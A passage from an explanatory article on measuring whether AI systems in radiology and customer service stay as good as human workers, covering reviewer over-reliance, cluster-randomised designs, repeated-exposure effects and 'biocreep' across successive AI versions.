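The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot adenomas in three months. If the AI caused the decline, it seems more likely that they paid less attention on days without it. Reduced attention would still lower the human baseline, but it might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

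### Agreement that grows over time

Staff who see the AI's answers may also come to agree with it more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a US hospital system that introduced software to look for blood clots in the lungs, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

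The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags as carefully. The study is descriptive and can't separate these explanations. Death rates were roughly unchanged, but they are too blunt a measure to show whether the radiologists' judgments improved. The trend partly reversed among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most often. They rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by year two and 50% by year five.

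This makes it risky to use radiologists' reports as the correct answers when evaluating the AI. By that standard, 70% of its flags would count as correct in the first year and 88% in the second, even if the software hadn't improved. An evaluator needs diagnoses from people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

A hospital could monitor its radiologists with Evans and colleagues' method of slipping scans with known answers into the ordinary queue. They suggest it as a routine quality check. The miss rate on these scans shows whether the radiologists are getting better or worse, without relying on their agreement with the AI.

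### Randomising workers, sites or weeks

Randomising individual cases can't remove interference when the same people work with and without the AI. The service can randomly choose some workers to always work without the AI and receive the full mix of cases. If workers learn from each other or share a queue, the service may have to randomise whole sites.

It can also alternate between weeks with and without the AI, in random order. This can work for effects on workload, which disappear quickly, but it works badly for skill and habits, because a worker doesn't recover a lost skill in a week. Switching the AI on and off by day in the Polish centres had the same weakness.

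These designs need more data, because cases handled by the same worker or site tend to have similar results. If each worker or site handles m cases, the required number of cases is multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between workers or sites. Suppose ρ is 0.01. With an average success rate of 94%, this means that their true success rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin and 80% power then needs:

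| What the service randomises | Cases each | Cases per group | Units per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | 984 | 984 |
| Workers | 100 | About 1,960 | 20 |
| Sites | 2,000 | About 20,700 | 11 |

The test needs about 10 sites per group, however many cases each site handles. The same minimum applies to weeks, so a service that alternates weekly needs months of data. On Taobao, randomising workers instead of chats cut the effective number of chats to a sixth.

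In the example service, a human-only group could take a random 10% of all 10,000 cases. As with a random holdout, stored routing decisions would show which cases the AI would have kept. Staff would have to handle these extra cases, about 720 in total. If ten workers share them and differ as much as those in the table, the expected interval for the AI's shortfall is about −5.8 to −1.2 points.

### Measuring the effect of repeated exposure

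Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects, which an invented trial of doctors in its tenth week can illustrate:

| Experience with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 90% |
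| Got it for the first time this week | 93% |
| Had it all along | 91% |
| Had it until this week, then lost it | 86% |

The *immediate effect* is 93 − 90 = +3 points. The *habituation effect* is 91 − 93 = −2, because doctors benefit less once they are used to the AI. These add up to the *global effect* of +1, the difference between always and never having the AI. The *skilling effect* is 86 − 90 = −4, the drop in unaided performance. A trial that switched the AI on and off for the same doctors might compare about 91% with 86% and show a benefit of nearly 5 points instead of 1.

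Randomising single decisions can also make an AI look less useful than it is. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow the AI more as they get used to it, while their unaided work stays the same. Let p be the share of decisions made with the AI, μ the share of its recommendations that are correct, and β the increase in agreement after long exposure. In a long trial, the error in the estimated benefit approaches

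$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta.$$

If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the trial understates the benefit by 4 points. People who have the AI for only half their decisions don't get as used to it as people who always have it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the AI, others never do, and the rest gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. Ten time steps give 20 different schedules, so the trial needs at least 20 people, and many more for a precise estimate. In simulations of growing over-reliance, the design estimated the global effect with less total error than randomising single decisions did, but only in trials with more than about 175 people when the exposure effect was strong (β = 0.2), or 3,678 when it was weak (β = 0.05).

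A small service is better off randomly assigning workers to always or never work with the AI. This measures the global effect more efficiently, although it can't show how much of the effect comes from habituation. The definitions cover AI that advises people, but the same design works when the AI takes whole cases, if "having the AI" means working in a team where the AI takes some of the cases.

### Three approvals can lose nine points

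The standard can also drift when a service compares each new AI version with the previous one. Suppose humans succeed on 94% of cases, the first version may be up to 3 points worse than humans, and each later version may be up to 3 points worse than the one before. Three approvals could then lower the success rate almost to 85%. Drug researchers call this problem *biocreep*.

This can be likely in a large service. Suppose each version is truly 2 percentage points worse than its predecessor, and each test has 20,000 cases per group. The three versions then have about a 97%, 94% and 89% chance of passing, so there is about a four-in-five chance that all three pass and the success rate falls from 94% to 88%.

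The service should require every version to be within 3 points of the *original human baseline*. The most reliable way to check this is to keep a human-only group, which gives a comparison on current cases. The service can raise the standard if humans get better at the work, but it shouldn't lower it if working beside the AI makes them worse.

A service without such a group can add up the differences from its earlier tests, but the total becomes less certain with each test. With 2,000 cases per group and a 94% success rate, each comparison has an interval of about 1.5 points on either side. The interval for the total grows to about 2.5 points on either side after three comparisons and 3.3 after five. At that point, the service could not show non-inferiority with a 3-point margin even if every comparison had found no difference. The sum also assumes that the earlier differences still apply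 to today's cases.

For scans or emails, the service can keep a set of cases with stored human answers and test every new version of the AI on it. The service has to keep the set out of the AI's training data and add new cases as the work changes. The new cases need new human answers, so the service again has to work out who can provide them.

This gets harder as fewer people do the work. The remaining staff may be specialists in difficult cases who haven't handled an ordinary one for years, and new hires may never have learned the job without AI. If only five workers are left and their success rates differ as much as in the earlier example, the success rate of such workers in general is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, however many cases the five handle.

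Before a service lets its last human team go, it should decide how many people will keep practising on the full mix of cases, and count their pay as part of the cost of using AI. If the AI's failure rate is below the margin, an audit of its cases can replace the human comparison. Otherwise, without a human team, the service will have no way to check whether the next version of the AI is still good enough.
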